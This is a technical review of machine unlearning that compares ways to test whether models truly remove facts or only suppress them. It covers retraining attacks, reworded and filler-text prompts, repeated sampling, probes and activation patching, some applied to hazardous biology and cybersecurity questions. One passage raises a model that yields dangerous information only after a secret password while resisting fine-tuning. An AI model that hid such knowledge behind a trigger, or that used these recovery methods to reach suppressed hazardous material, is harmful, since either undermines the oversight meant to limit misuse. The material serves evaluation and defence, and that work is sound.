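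Other researchers use similar words for weaker or different conditions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls knowledge erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring the answer back while the weights stay unchanged. It therefore counts RMU as erasure. RMU pushes the model's activations on unwanted material towards a random vector. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, so RMU would be suppression by Deeb and Roger's standard.

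*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal in terms of the training data. A developer removes a document's effect by training a new model without it, or by using a method that gives the same result. If two documents give the founding year and the developer leaves out one but overlooks the other, the first document's effect is gone but the model can still give the year.

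### How much a wrong answer gives away

Deeb and Roger state their condition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If X is what somebody can observe and Y is the right answer, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after seeing X. When N answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits. Write θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

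I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Somebody could study every number in the unlearned model and still be no better at guessing the answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, 1948 and 1949, which are equally likely to someone who doesn't know the right one. Their uncertainty is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Now suppose a model always picks the wrong year. Its accuracy is zero, but it hasn't lost the information, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can get the right year by choosing the other one. Its reply removes all the uncertainty and so provides the full bit. A model that had lost the information would be right half the time.

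Another hypothetical model always avoids the right option and picks evenly among the other three. If all four options are equally likely to be right, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 4, or 2 bits. One reply rules out only the option it names, which leaves three candidates and log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty, about 1.58. The reply therefore provides 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.42 bits, of information about the right option.

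A model that never gives the right answer to a four-option question can still have that answer in its weights, and a tester can recover it by asking repeatedly. If the model picks evenly among the three wrong options, ten replies will include all three about 95% of the time, and the missing option is the answer. A tester who can read the probabilities of the options needs to ask only once, because the right one has a probability of zero.

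More generally, if a model is right with probability a and spreads its errors evenly over the other K − 1 options, one reply gives away

log₂ K + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ [(1 − a) / (K − 1)]

| Accuracy with four options | Information in one reply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 bits |
| 10% | 0.10 bits |
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 61% | 0.42 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

A score of zero is as much a sign of remaining knowledge as a score of 61%, because a model without the knowledge would get some questions right by guessing. Accuracy below the level of guessing is therefore evidence of suppression, provided that the gap is too large to be chance. On 157 questions with four options, a model that guesses will usually score between about 18% and 32%. Even a score of 25% doesn't prove removal, because the model may guess in reply to this prompt while its weights still store the answer.

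Some unlearning methods aim for a pattern of answers that would reveal the right one. Random Incorrect Answer, a method Deeb and Roger tested, trains the model on every wrong option of a question and never on the right one. If it worked perfectly, the model would give every option except the right one.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Measuring the mutual information directly would take many models trained in worlds with different answers. Deeb and Roger use a practical test instead:

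1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another. Two of theirs are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. Split them at random into five groups of 157. One becomes the test group, and the other four, with 628 facts, become the retraining group.
3. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers to the retraining group.
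5. Measure its accuracy on the test group.

If retraining a model on the date of a Spanish king's accession after unlearning restores its answer about when Pac-Man appeared, that answer must still have been in the weights, because it can't be worked out from the king's date. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers the hypothesis that unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all the facts together, and that retraining on some of them would disable it for the rest.

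Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = test-group accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / test-group accuracy of the original model after retraining

Researchers also retrain the original model, because practice with the question format can raise accuracy by itself. If the original then reaches 70% and the unlearned model 62%, the recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. This formula doesn't correct for guessing, so a model that knew none of the facts would still score 25% and have a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies gives 37/45, which means the unlearned model has regained 82% of the original's lead over guessing.

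Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, Random Incorrect Answer and Gradient Difference (GradDiff), a variant of gradient ascent. The facts came from four sources:

- Years, a set of twentieth-century events and their dates.
- MMLU, a general knowledge test, divided into broad subjects that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped, a selection from the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity.
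- Random Birthdays, which pairs invented names with random birth years.

The model had learned the first three kinds of fact in its original training, but Deeb and Roger had to teach it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They used ordinary sentences to make the model unlearn each fact, then retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions, so that the result would not depend on a single format.

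For facts from the original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material during unlearning. Gentle unlearning settings don't seem to explain these high rates, because retraining still restored much of the lost knowledge of the Years facts when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

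For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but Gradient Difference and Random Incorrect Answer had rates below 35%. To check that learning some birthdays does not help a model guess others, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, probably above the 25% chance level partly because they took the best result over several settings and stages of training. If the model that knew the birthdays scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce.

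Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does with its fictitious authors, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from the original training. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the result depended on its details. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it for those two methods.

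### When a low recovery rate proves little

High accuracy after retraining shows that the weights still held the facts. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the retraining may have failed to recover them.

Deeb and Roger tested this with birthdays that they knew were still in the model. They taught the facts by training only the first half of the model's layers, and it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so unlearning could not remove the stored facts. They also had the model keep other birthdays, so it had to hide particular people's dates rather than the whole subject. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the target birthdays to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding. Because the main birthday experiment also used Gradient Difference for unlearning, this result makes the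 low recovery there more convincing as a sign of removal.

However, Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because recovering one fact would not recover the others. A comment on Roger's post about the study raises a more worrying possibility. If developers learned to make models resist fine-tuning, a model might give dangerous information only after a secret password. Someone who had the weights but not the password could retrain the model and find nothing. The weights would still depend on the right answers, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the developer would not have removed the information. So far such resistance has been weak. When Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, they recovered the information after trying more retraining settings.

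### Later methods under the same test

The 88% figure describes three methods from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since used the split test to develop new ones. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which block the answer while other layers keep it. Its method, KUnBR, finds the blocks of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set. It puts each block back into the original model, which has no cover layers, runs unlearning there, and then returns the block.

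In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, and retraining easily reversed those changes. Their method leaves these directions out of the unlearning objective, so training has to work on the others. It worked best when combined with two earlier techniques.

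The table gives test-group accuracy in per cent for models with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Facts | Original model | RMU, after retraining | Newer method, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years (Guo and colleagues) | 63.2 | 68.3 | 36.0 |
| WMDP-Deduped (Guo and colleagues) | 65.6 | 64.9 | 38.8 |
| Years (Xiao and colleagues) | 68.4 | 64.3 | 30.9 |
| Cybersecurity (Xiao and colleagues) | 57.6 | 54.6 | 31.6 |
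| Biology (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0 | 49.8 | 26.4 |

The best method cut the model's lead over guessing on the biology questions from 39 points to 1.4. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. Deeb and Roger's result therefore no longer describes the best available methods.

Whether the newer methods remove the facts is less certain. In Xiao and colleagues' own analysis, the share of an unlearning change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

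1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variation in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variation. A hundred times as many steps would bring that to 90% as well. By this formula, the method makes recovery slow rather than impossible. Xiao and colleagues add a further argument that even unlimited retraining would not reliably restore these directions, because the corrections from different examples cancel out. They acknowledge that they did not test other routes, such as adversarial prompts or compressing the weights.

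Their results also fit the point about scores below chance. For the cybersecurity questions, they published ten variants of the best combination. Three scored about 20% after unlearning and rose to about 37% after retraining. The other seven started between 22% and 26% and reached only 31% to 33%. On biology, the two variants with the lowest scores before retraining had the highest scores after it. The variants differ in other ways, so the low scores may not explain the larger recovery, but on both sets a developer who chose the variant with the lowest accuracy after unlearning would have picked one of those that regained the most.

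Guo and colleagues use a different recovery score, the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy before it. This can favour a method that barely worked. On the birthdays, KUnBR went from 36.9% to 43.9%, while NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, went from 71.3% to 78.3%. Both have a recovery of 7 points, although the model treated with NPO still knew most of the answers before retraining. Gradient Difference lowered accuracy only to 64.9% in their test, so most of the knowledge was never hidden, let alone removed. That would explain why its accuracy after retraining, 80.2%, appears to conflict with Deeb and Roger's result for birthdays.

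### Facts that follow from other facts

Deeb and Roger limit their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out most founding years for the World Health Organization, but it isn't enough to choose between 1948 and 1949. The restriction is necessary because a very different answer would change much else in the training texts. If the organisation dated from 1919, accounts of international politics between the wars would mention it. The weights would differ even if the model had never read the founding year, and no method that preserved knowledge of general history could remove that difference. For guessable facts, a more reasonable condition is that the weights reveal no more about the answer than the retained knowledge implies.

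Sometimes the facts a model retains fully imply the one it lost. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "deep" only if nobody can deduce the target fact from the facts that remain. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two Harry Potter characters, are siblings. The model retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, so it can still deduce the answer.

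Wang and colleagues chose 100 such facts for each of two models and searched for chains of other facts that implied them. They then compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, and the targets with a smaller selection of supporting facts. To make this selection, they weighted each fact by the model's confidence in it and chose the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, called a minimum cut. In the siblings example, forgetting who one child's parents are would be enough to break the chain.

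The chain score measures how far unlearning has lowered the model's confidence in the weakest fact in a chain, since one wrong fact is enough to break the chain. The score is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the model now gets any fact in the chain wrong. The table shows the results for gradient ascent.

| Model and forget set | Chain score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
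| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 0.55 | 89% | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 0.70 |

Unlearning every supporting fact badly damaged the Gemma model, although its score on general knowledge fell only from 76% to 74%. Its perfect chain score does not show selective forgetting, because its answers to all the nearby questions also changed. Unlearning only the minimum cut avoided this but left many chains usable. On Qwen, the minimum cut was nearly as effective as unlearning the full set and did slightly less damage to nearby knowledge.

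These scores come from multiple-choice answers given right after unlearning, with no retraining. They show which facts the models still give, but the weights may store many more. A developer can therefore try to unlearn a thorough set of facts and still only suppress them.

A wide forget set may also include facts that the developer has no reason to remove. For example, Marta Lind, an invented private person, wants a model to forget why she lost her job. Even if the developer removes every trace of the newspaper article about her, other articles may report that her employer closed its local office that month. Removing that fact would protect her better, but the model would also lose legitimate local news.

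### Why a capability is harder to define

Writing computer code and planning a chemical synthesis are capabilities rather than facts. They have no single answer that could have been different, so the formula has no Y. A developer could instead aim for the weights of a model that never acquired the skill, but it is unclear which texts its training data should exclude. Bogen and colleagues point out that somebody could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing all school chemistry would prevent that, but would also remove much harmless and useful knowledge.

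The split test fails for a similar reason. Practice on some programming problems helps a model with others, even if it had little skill to begin with, so better performance on the test group would not show that unlearning had left the skill in place. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test does not cover capabilities. When they prepared the WMDP questions, they removed those that depend on a skill, such as working out which inputs make a piece of code return a certain value. Their filters, which also removed near-duplicates, kept 785 of about 3,260 questions and discarded many suitable ones by mistake. The recovery rates for hazardous knowledge therefore apply to separate facts, such as which setting runs a script without a warning, and don't measure whether a model can plan an attack.

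What a model can do also depends on what the user supplies. Bogen and colleagues describe how a user can put information the model has unlearned into the prompt, and the model then reasons with it as before. A model that has lost a dangerous recipe might still explain one that the user found elsewhere.

An isolated fact is fully removed when the model retains zero bits of information about it. A capability has no such clear endpoint, because it comes in degrees and a capable model can rebuild it from general knowledge. A claim to have removed a capability therefore needs to set limits on what a user may add, such as training, outside material or expert help. Two developers could choose different limits and reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

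### Whether a developer needs removal

Gradient ascent and related methods are intended to remove knowledge, but the evidence Ren and colleagues review suggests that they mostly suppress it. The model seems to treat any mention of the forgotten material as a signal to act ignorant. No theory guarantees that an existing method removes anything from a large language model. Ren and colleagues conclude that suppression may be sufficient for a commercial product if the model doesn't reproduce the material in expected use. They want removal to remain a central aim of research, partly because it could help researchers understand how models store knowledge.

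Bogen and colleagues argue that people often want suppression, because removing training data may not prevent the output they object to. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are personal photographs that show the character. Removal may also fail to protect privacy, since a model that has never seen a patient's records may infer an illness from data on similar people and the details in a user's prompt.

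In other cases suppression is not enough. If a company used somebody's data without consent, hiding the output does not undo that use. Researchers often read the right to erasure in European data protection law as covering trained models, but Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute this. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Suppression can conflict with deletion, because a filter that blocks a private fact may need a stored copy of that fact to recognise it.

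Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removal, since in principle it would be enough to make dangerous information too hard to reach. But they argue that developers tend to overestimate how well suppression holds, because nobody can try every prompt. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Roger argues that removing memorised facts would end the concern about their misuse, and that a fairly simple experiment can test whether they have been removed. Deeb and Roger recommend that anyone who proposes an unlearning method state whether it should remove information or only make it harder to reach, so that others know which test to apply.

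Much of this disagreement depends on who can access the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats suppression as a defence against outsiders who send ordinary prompts, whereas true forgetting would work even against people with full access to the model. The paper describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge.

A company that keeps its model behind an interface can filter questions and replies, watch for attempts to evade the filters, and repair weaknesses. Suppression may be enough there, as long as nobody steals the weights and customers cannot fine-tune the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses these protections. Bogen and colleagues note that an open model cannot enforce such filters by itself, so each developer who uses it must add them. The company also cannot recall the copies. Xiao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning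 on an unrelated task can bring the knowledge back, so someone can undo the unlearning without intending to.

Removal would last even after the model's weights are published, but it cannot stop people from teaching the model the same facts again. For example, anyone with the weights could retrain the model on an encyclopedia to restore the founding year of the World Health Organization. Removal therefore protects best against the spread of information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as the contents of a single newspaper article about Marta Lind.

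## Looking for suppressed knowledge in answers and internal states

A tester can look for suppressed knowledge without training the model any further. The simplest tests need only the model's replies, so even an outside customer can run them. Others need its probabilities or activations. In all of these tests, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If a test brings out an answer that the tester did not supply and the model could hardly have guessed, the weights must still hold that answer. If no answer comes out, it may be gone, or the test may have missed it.

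### Rewording the question

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gave the WMDP biology questions to models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3) treated with eight unlearning methods. They asked each question as written and in altered forms, for example as a conversation, as a poem, in another language, without technical terms, or after a passage of unrelated filler text.

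The results differed widely between methods. Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly before unlearning and about 30% after unlearning with a method called ELM. Putting one kind of filler text in front of the question raised accuracy to 57.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over guessing was 41.5 points before unlearning, about 5 after it, and 32.3 with the filler. The filler had nothing to do with biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. Accuracy also rose in three other models treated with ELM, from 29–34% to 47–59%.

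Small differences in the alteration had large effects. Filler text in two other languages raised the Zephyr model's accuracy only to about 39%, and poems and translations left it between 24% and 32%. A tester who tried only poems and translations would have seen no sign of the missing knowledge.

Rewording the questions had little effect on the Zephyr model treated with RMU. The model often failed to name an option. Only 37% of its replies to the original questions were a plain option letter, and 39% of those were right. Jang, Hossain and colleagues see some support in this for the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses answers at the output. However, on the remaining questions the most probable letter was right only 25% of the time, so the bad format was not hiding many correct answers. The model may just have replied with a plain letter to the easier questions.

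Two other methods, PB&J and RR, were also stable under rewording and left general ability largely intact. The remaining four were stable too, but their models did worse on a short test of general knowledge, so part of their apparent success may come from damage to the model. Even RMU's stability does not show that it removed the knowledge, because retraining brought back most of the hidden facts in Deeb and Roger's test.

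A more drastic alteration leaves out the name of what the model was supposed to forget. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person or product by one fact and asks the model to pick out a second fact about it. After unlearning with three methods, Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of these questions correctly, compared with 100% before. In about nine cases out of ten, it wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning.

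Only one of the three methods, NPO, left a clear contrast between direct and indirect questions, which would suggest that knowledge survives behind a blocked name. NPO lowered overlap with the old answers on direct questions from 0.31 to 0.11. The other two methods barely blocked the name, lowering overlap only to 0.27 and 0.28. Models that have never undergone unlearning also do worse without names. GPT-5.4 lost 21 percentage points on questions about little-known actors, so a wrong answer to a question without names is poor evidence of forgetting.

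### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding, which shows only one reply per question. If the old answer has become the second most probable reply, the benchmark misses it, but users of a model that samples its replies will sometimes see it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk with

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)]

Here S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k sampled replies to the same question, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full one, and E is the average over repeated draws. The metric therefore describes the most revealing of k replies. If a reply either leaks or does not, and leaks with probability p, the formula becomes

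leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an unlearned model gives the founding year of the World Health Organization in 2% of its replies, a single reply will probably not include it. In 100 replies, the probability that the year appears at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

In practice the tester doesn't know p. Reisizadeh and colleagues sample n replies, count the c that leak, and work out what share of all possible groups of k replies contains at least one leak:

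estimated leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The estimate is right on average but can be far off for a single question. With 200 replies and a true leak rate of 2%, we would expect four to leak, which gives an estimate of 0.94 for k = 100. If only two leak, the estimate is 0.75. Averaging over many questions reduces this error.

The table shows results with unrestricted sampling for a small Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors. A separate classifier labeled whether each reply implied the true answer.

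| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw the facts, yet it reaches 0.622 with 128 samples. Some of these leaks are presumably lucky guesses, and others may be marking errors. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one in a set of 128 harmless replies 72% of the time. A guess can also easily pass for a memory. In one of the paper's examples, from a set of news articles, the model had to say which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. The retrained model had never read the article, but one of its 64 replies gave the correct number, 669.

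The retrained model's curve also rises, so a rising curve doesn't prove that a model has suppressed knowledge. The curves for GradDiff and NPO stay above the retrained model's, which suggests that some knowledge remains. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model's replies, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and trains the model against them. The researchers present its near-zero score as a success, which it is for a developer who never wants the old answer to appear. But that score is below the retrained model's, so RULE overshoots if the goal is to match that model.

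Sampling settings also affect how much leakage a test finds. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more samples, even when other settings favoured variety, because top-p sampling had already excluded the less likely tokens. A tester should use the real product's settings, or looser ones if users can change them.

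Failing to find the answer in 100 samples rules out only fairly frequent leaks. If the true leak rate were 3%, a tester would see no leak about 5% of the time, and a service that receives the question a million times could leak the answer up to 30,000 times. A model can also pass this test because it is broken. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions however many samples they drew, but it wrote gibberish when it had to answer in its own words.

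### Inferring the fact from related ones

The facts a model keeps may still imply one it no longer states, as with the Weasley siblings. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this weakens unlearning.

They chose 200 facts that each of two models knew and applied five unlearning methods in several variants. They then asked the unlearned model about possible related facts from a public database, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the permitted replies, and kept those it confirmed with enough confidence. The facts had to form chains of at most three steps from the subject of the target fact to its object. A stronger language model looked only at the facts that survived and rated from 0 to 5 how firmly they implied the target. The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

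(rating before − rating after) / rating before

If the rating falls from 5 to 2, for example, effectiveness is 0.6. Wei and colleagues also calculated this score from the target fact alone. Taking related facts into account lowered effectiveness by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them.

Some of the largest percentage falls are nearly meaningless because unlearning had done almost nothing in those settings. For example, a drop from 0.006 to 0.001 is a fall of 83%. In the 12 settings where the direct score was above 0.6, the falls ranged from 2% to 31%.

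The strength of the inference also varies. In one case, a model became unsure whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still confirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two answers, but an architect can work for a company without designing every building it owns.

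A positive result shows that someone could infer the fact from what the model still says, but it doesn't show that the model stores the fact itself. A model retrained on everything except the sentence about Brookfield Place might give the same two clues. Wei and colleagues compare each unlearned model only with its own earlier state, which can't show whether the fact is still stored or can only be inferred. The distinction may not matter to someone worried about privacy, since others can learn the fact either way.

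A search that finds no suppressed knowledge may have missed evidence that is absent from the database or spread over a longer chain than the search covers. Damage can also look like thorough unlearning, because a model that stops answering "Yes" leaves no evidence to find. After unlearning, one Llama model had a direct effectiveness of 0.959 but gave the same reply as before to only 14.5% of questions about unrelated neighbouring facts.

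### Training a probe on the activations

A tester with access to a model's activations can look for knowledge that never appears in its replies. Suppose the model was meant to forget the founding years of 500 organisations. The tester gives it true and false statements about these years and records the activations at one layer. The tester then trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones using 400 of the organisations, and tests it on the other 100 because the probe could have memorised the labels it was trained on.

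If the probe classifies 80% of the new statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%, the model may still not remember most of the founding years. The probe was trained on the right answers and may have learned the task itself, for example that bodies with "United Nations" in their name date from after 1945. Training an identical probe on a model that never saw the forget set controls for this. If that probe reaches 75%, the forgotten facts can explain only the remaining five points. As a second check, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new organisations. If it does better, the test is flawed.

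*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) applies probes to models that write computer code. When a software library retires a function, developers may want a model to stop recommending it. The paper's benchmark, CodeUnlearn-Bench, has six tests, ranging from direct prompting to probes at every layer. The researchers applied it to four unlearning methods on models with about 7 billion parameters:

- Ordinary fine-tuning.
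- Gradient ascent combined with training on material to be kept.
- ReLearn, which trains the model on substitute answers.
- A method that shifts the weights along a chosen direction, taking account of how important each weight is.

At every stage of unlearning that the paper examined, probes could distinguish retired functions from current ones about as well as in the original model. A little further training also made the models recommend retired functions again, in two model families and for two libraries. The paper concludes that the methods suppress the old recommendations without erasing the knowledge behind them.

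The probe result alone shows only that unlearning left the difference between retired and current functions detectable in the activations. A model might show this difference simply because it recognises the current functions, as the developer wants, and not the retired ones. Probing a model that had never seen the retired functions would show how much of the signal comes from knowledge of them. The return of the old recommendations after further training is stronger evidence that this knowledge remained, provided that the training didn't teach them again.

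### Restoring features in image classifiers

A tester can also change the activations and see whether the lost behaviour returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression or Deletion* with 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. (The first author is not the Jang of the rewording study.) They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled pictures, and fine-tuned it on two small sets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The classifier then had to forget birds in CIFAR-10 or petrol pumps in ImageNette.

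They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 or 40 features most specific to the class. Switching these off in the original classifier lowered its accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and barely affected the others. For each picture of the forgotten class, they then changed the same features in the unlearned model to

new value = unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value)

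and let the remaining layers finish the classification. If the model recognised the class again, they counted the knowledge as suppressed. If not, they counted it as deleted.

The table shows the percentage of pictures of the forgotten class that some of the models recognised after restoration at layer 8 or layer 10. Before restoration, every model listed recognised fewer than 10% of these pictures.

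| Method | CIFAR-10, layer 8 | CIFAR-10, layer 10 | ImageNette, layer 8 | ImageNette, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the pretrained network | 95.7% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 99.0% |
| Random labels | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| L1-Sparse | 97.6% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| SalUn | 63.3% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 100% |
| UNSIR | 38.5% | 86.7% | 20.8% | 82.3% |
| Bad-T | 0.5% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
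| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jang, Lee and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class, while EU-K, which resets some layers, deletes it. The first row shows that restoration worked almost as well on the model retrained without the forget set as on any other, although such retraining is the usual standard for successful unlearning. The researchers attribute this to features left over from pretraining and recommend methods that alter the layers holding them.

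The test itself may also explain the result. The restored values come from the original classifier, which still recognises birds. With α = 1 the features would return to their original values, but the researchers set α to 10. A feature at 0 in the unlearned model and 1 in the original therefore becomes 10, ten times its original value. Such a strong signal might make the remaining layers output "bird" whatever the unlearned model had computed from the picture. Adding the same features while the model processes pictures of cats would test this. If the model then classified the cats as birds, the injected features would be supplying the answer.

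Retraining used no pictures labelled as birds, so the model can't have learned from retraining examples which of the ten outputs stands for birds. It may have reached the bird output by elimination, because training had lowered that output for pictures of the other nine classes, and the amplified bird features resemble none of those classes.

EU-K's zero is equally open to doubt. Resetting layers can break the connection between the injected features and the output "bird". The test then fails even if earlier layers still respond to birds as before.

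### Choosing the comparison model

Whether the retrained model has "kept" something depends on what the developer promised to remove. If the developer promised to remove the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the model retrained from the pretrained network is the right comparison, because it was never trained on those pictures. Its score is what the test produces when unlearning has fully succeeded. If a method also scores 99%, the test gives no evidence that it retained anything from those pictures. At layer 8 on ImageNette, SalUn, UNSIR and random labels all score below the retrained model's 43.4%, and L1-Sparse is the only method in the table that scores above it.

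If the developer promised a model that cannot recognise birds at all, retraining only the last stage would not be enough, because the network had already been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which includes birds. The right comparison would then be a network also pretrained without birds. Training it would take far more computation, and even that network would learn about wings from aeroplanes and about eyes and legs from other animals. The experiment doesn't include such a network, so it cannot separate specific knowledge of birds from general visual features that help recognise them.

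Researchers could also compare the model with a network that has random weights. Jang, Lee and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders extracted features from randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. Finding a feature therefore does not by itself show that training put knowledge there.

The same choice arises with language models. TOFU's reference model can start from pretrained weights because the authors in its dataset are invented. Such a reference would be useless for the founding year of the World Health Organization, because the pretrained weights already contain that year.

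### Knowledge that internal tests miss

The logit lens is a popular way to read activations without training a probe. It applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as though the computation ended there. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) used it on models they had trained to reply "forgot" whenever a special marker in the prompt named the answer. When a Llama model was asked where the Eiffel Tower is, with Paris marked as forbidden, its top word was "Paris" in earlier layers and changed to "forgot" only in the last. They describe this as pretending to forget, which is hardly surprising because they had trained the model to withhold answers on request.

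The lens does poorly on these models, which are a good test of it because they certainly still have the knowledge. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers at which the right answer ranked first. The average count ranged from 0 to 0.42 and was lowest, between 0 and 0.05, when training had changed only the last layer. The earlier layers of those models were unchanged and can't have lost any knowledge, yet the researchers read the low scores as a sign of aggressive forgetting.

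Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, offer a test that relies less on a fixed reading. It needs the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model. The tester runs the original model on a question and its answer, but replaces the activations at one layer with those of the reference model. The log-probability of the answer drops, because the reference model doesn't know it. The tester then repeats this with the unlearned model's activations and calculates

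erasure at a layer = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the reference model

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The overall score is an average weighted toward layers where the reference model causes a larger drop. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the reference model's, and 0 means the original model can still recover the answer from the unlearned model's activations.

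In one example, a model trained to say "I don't know" was meant to forget that an author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299, which gives an erasure score of 0.23 (0.299/1.299). The score over all layers was 0.209, whereas a comparable score based on the logit lens was 0.801. Unlearning had apparently changed how the activations encoded the answer, so the original model's later layers could still decode it but the logit lens could not.

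Across 60 models with a known training history, the patching score separated those that had learned the facts from those that had not with an AUROC of 0.971, against 0.927 for the lens. The patching score can still conflict with other tests. One model treated with a method called UNDIAL had a patching score of 0.871, well above the 0.77 threshold that best separated the two groups, but scored only 0.091 on tests of whether the forget set had been in its training data, where 1 matches the reference model.

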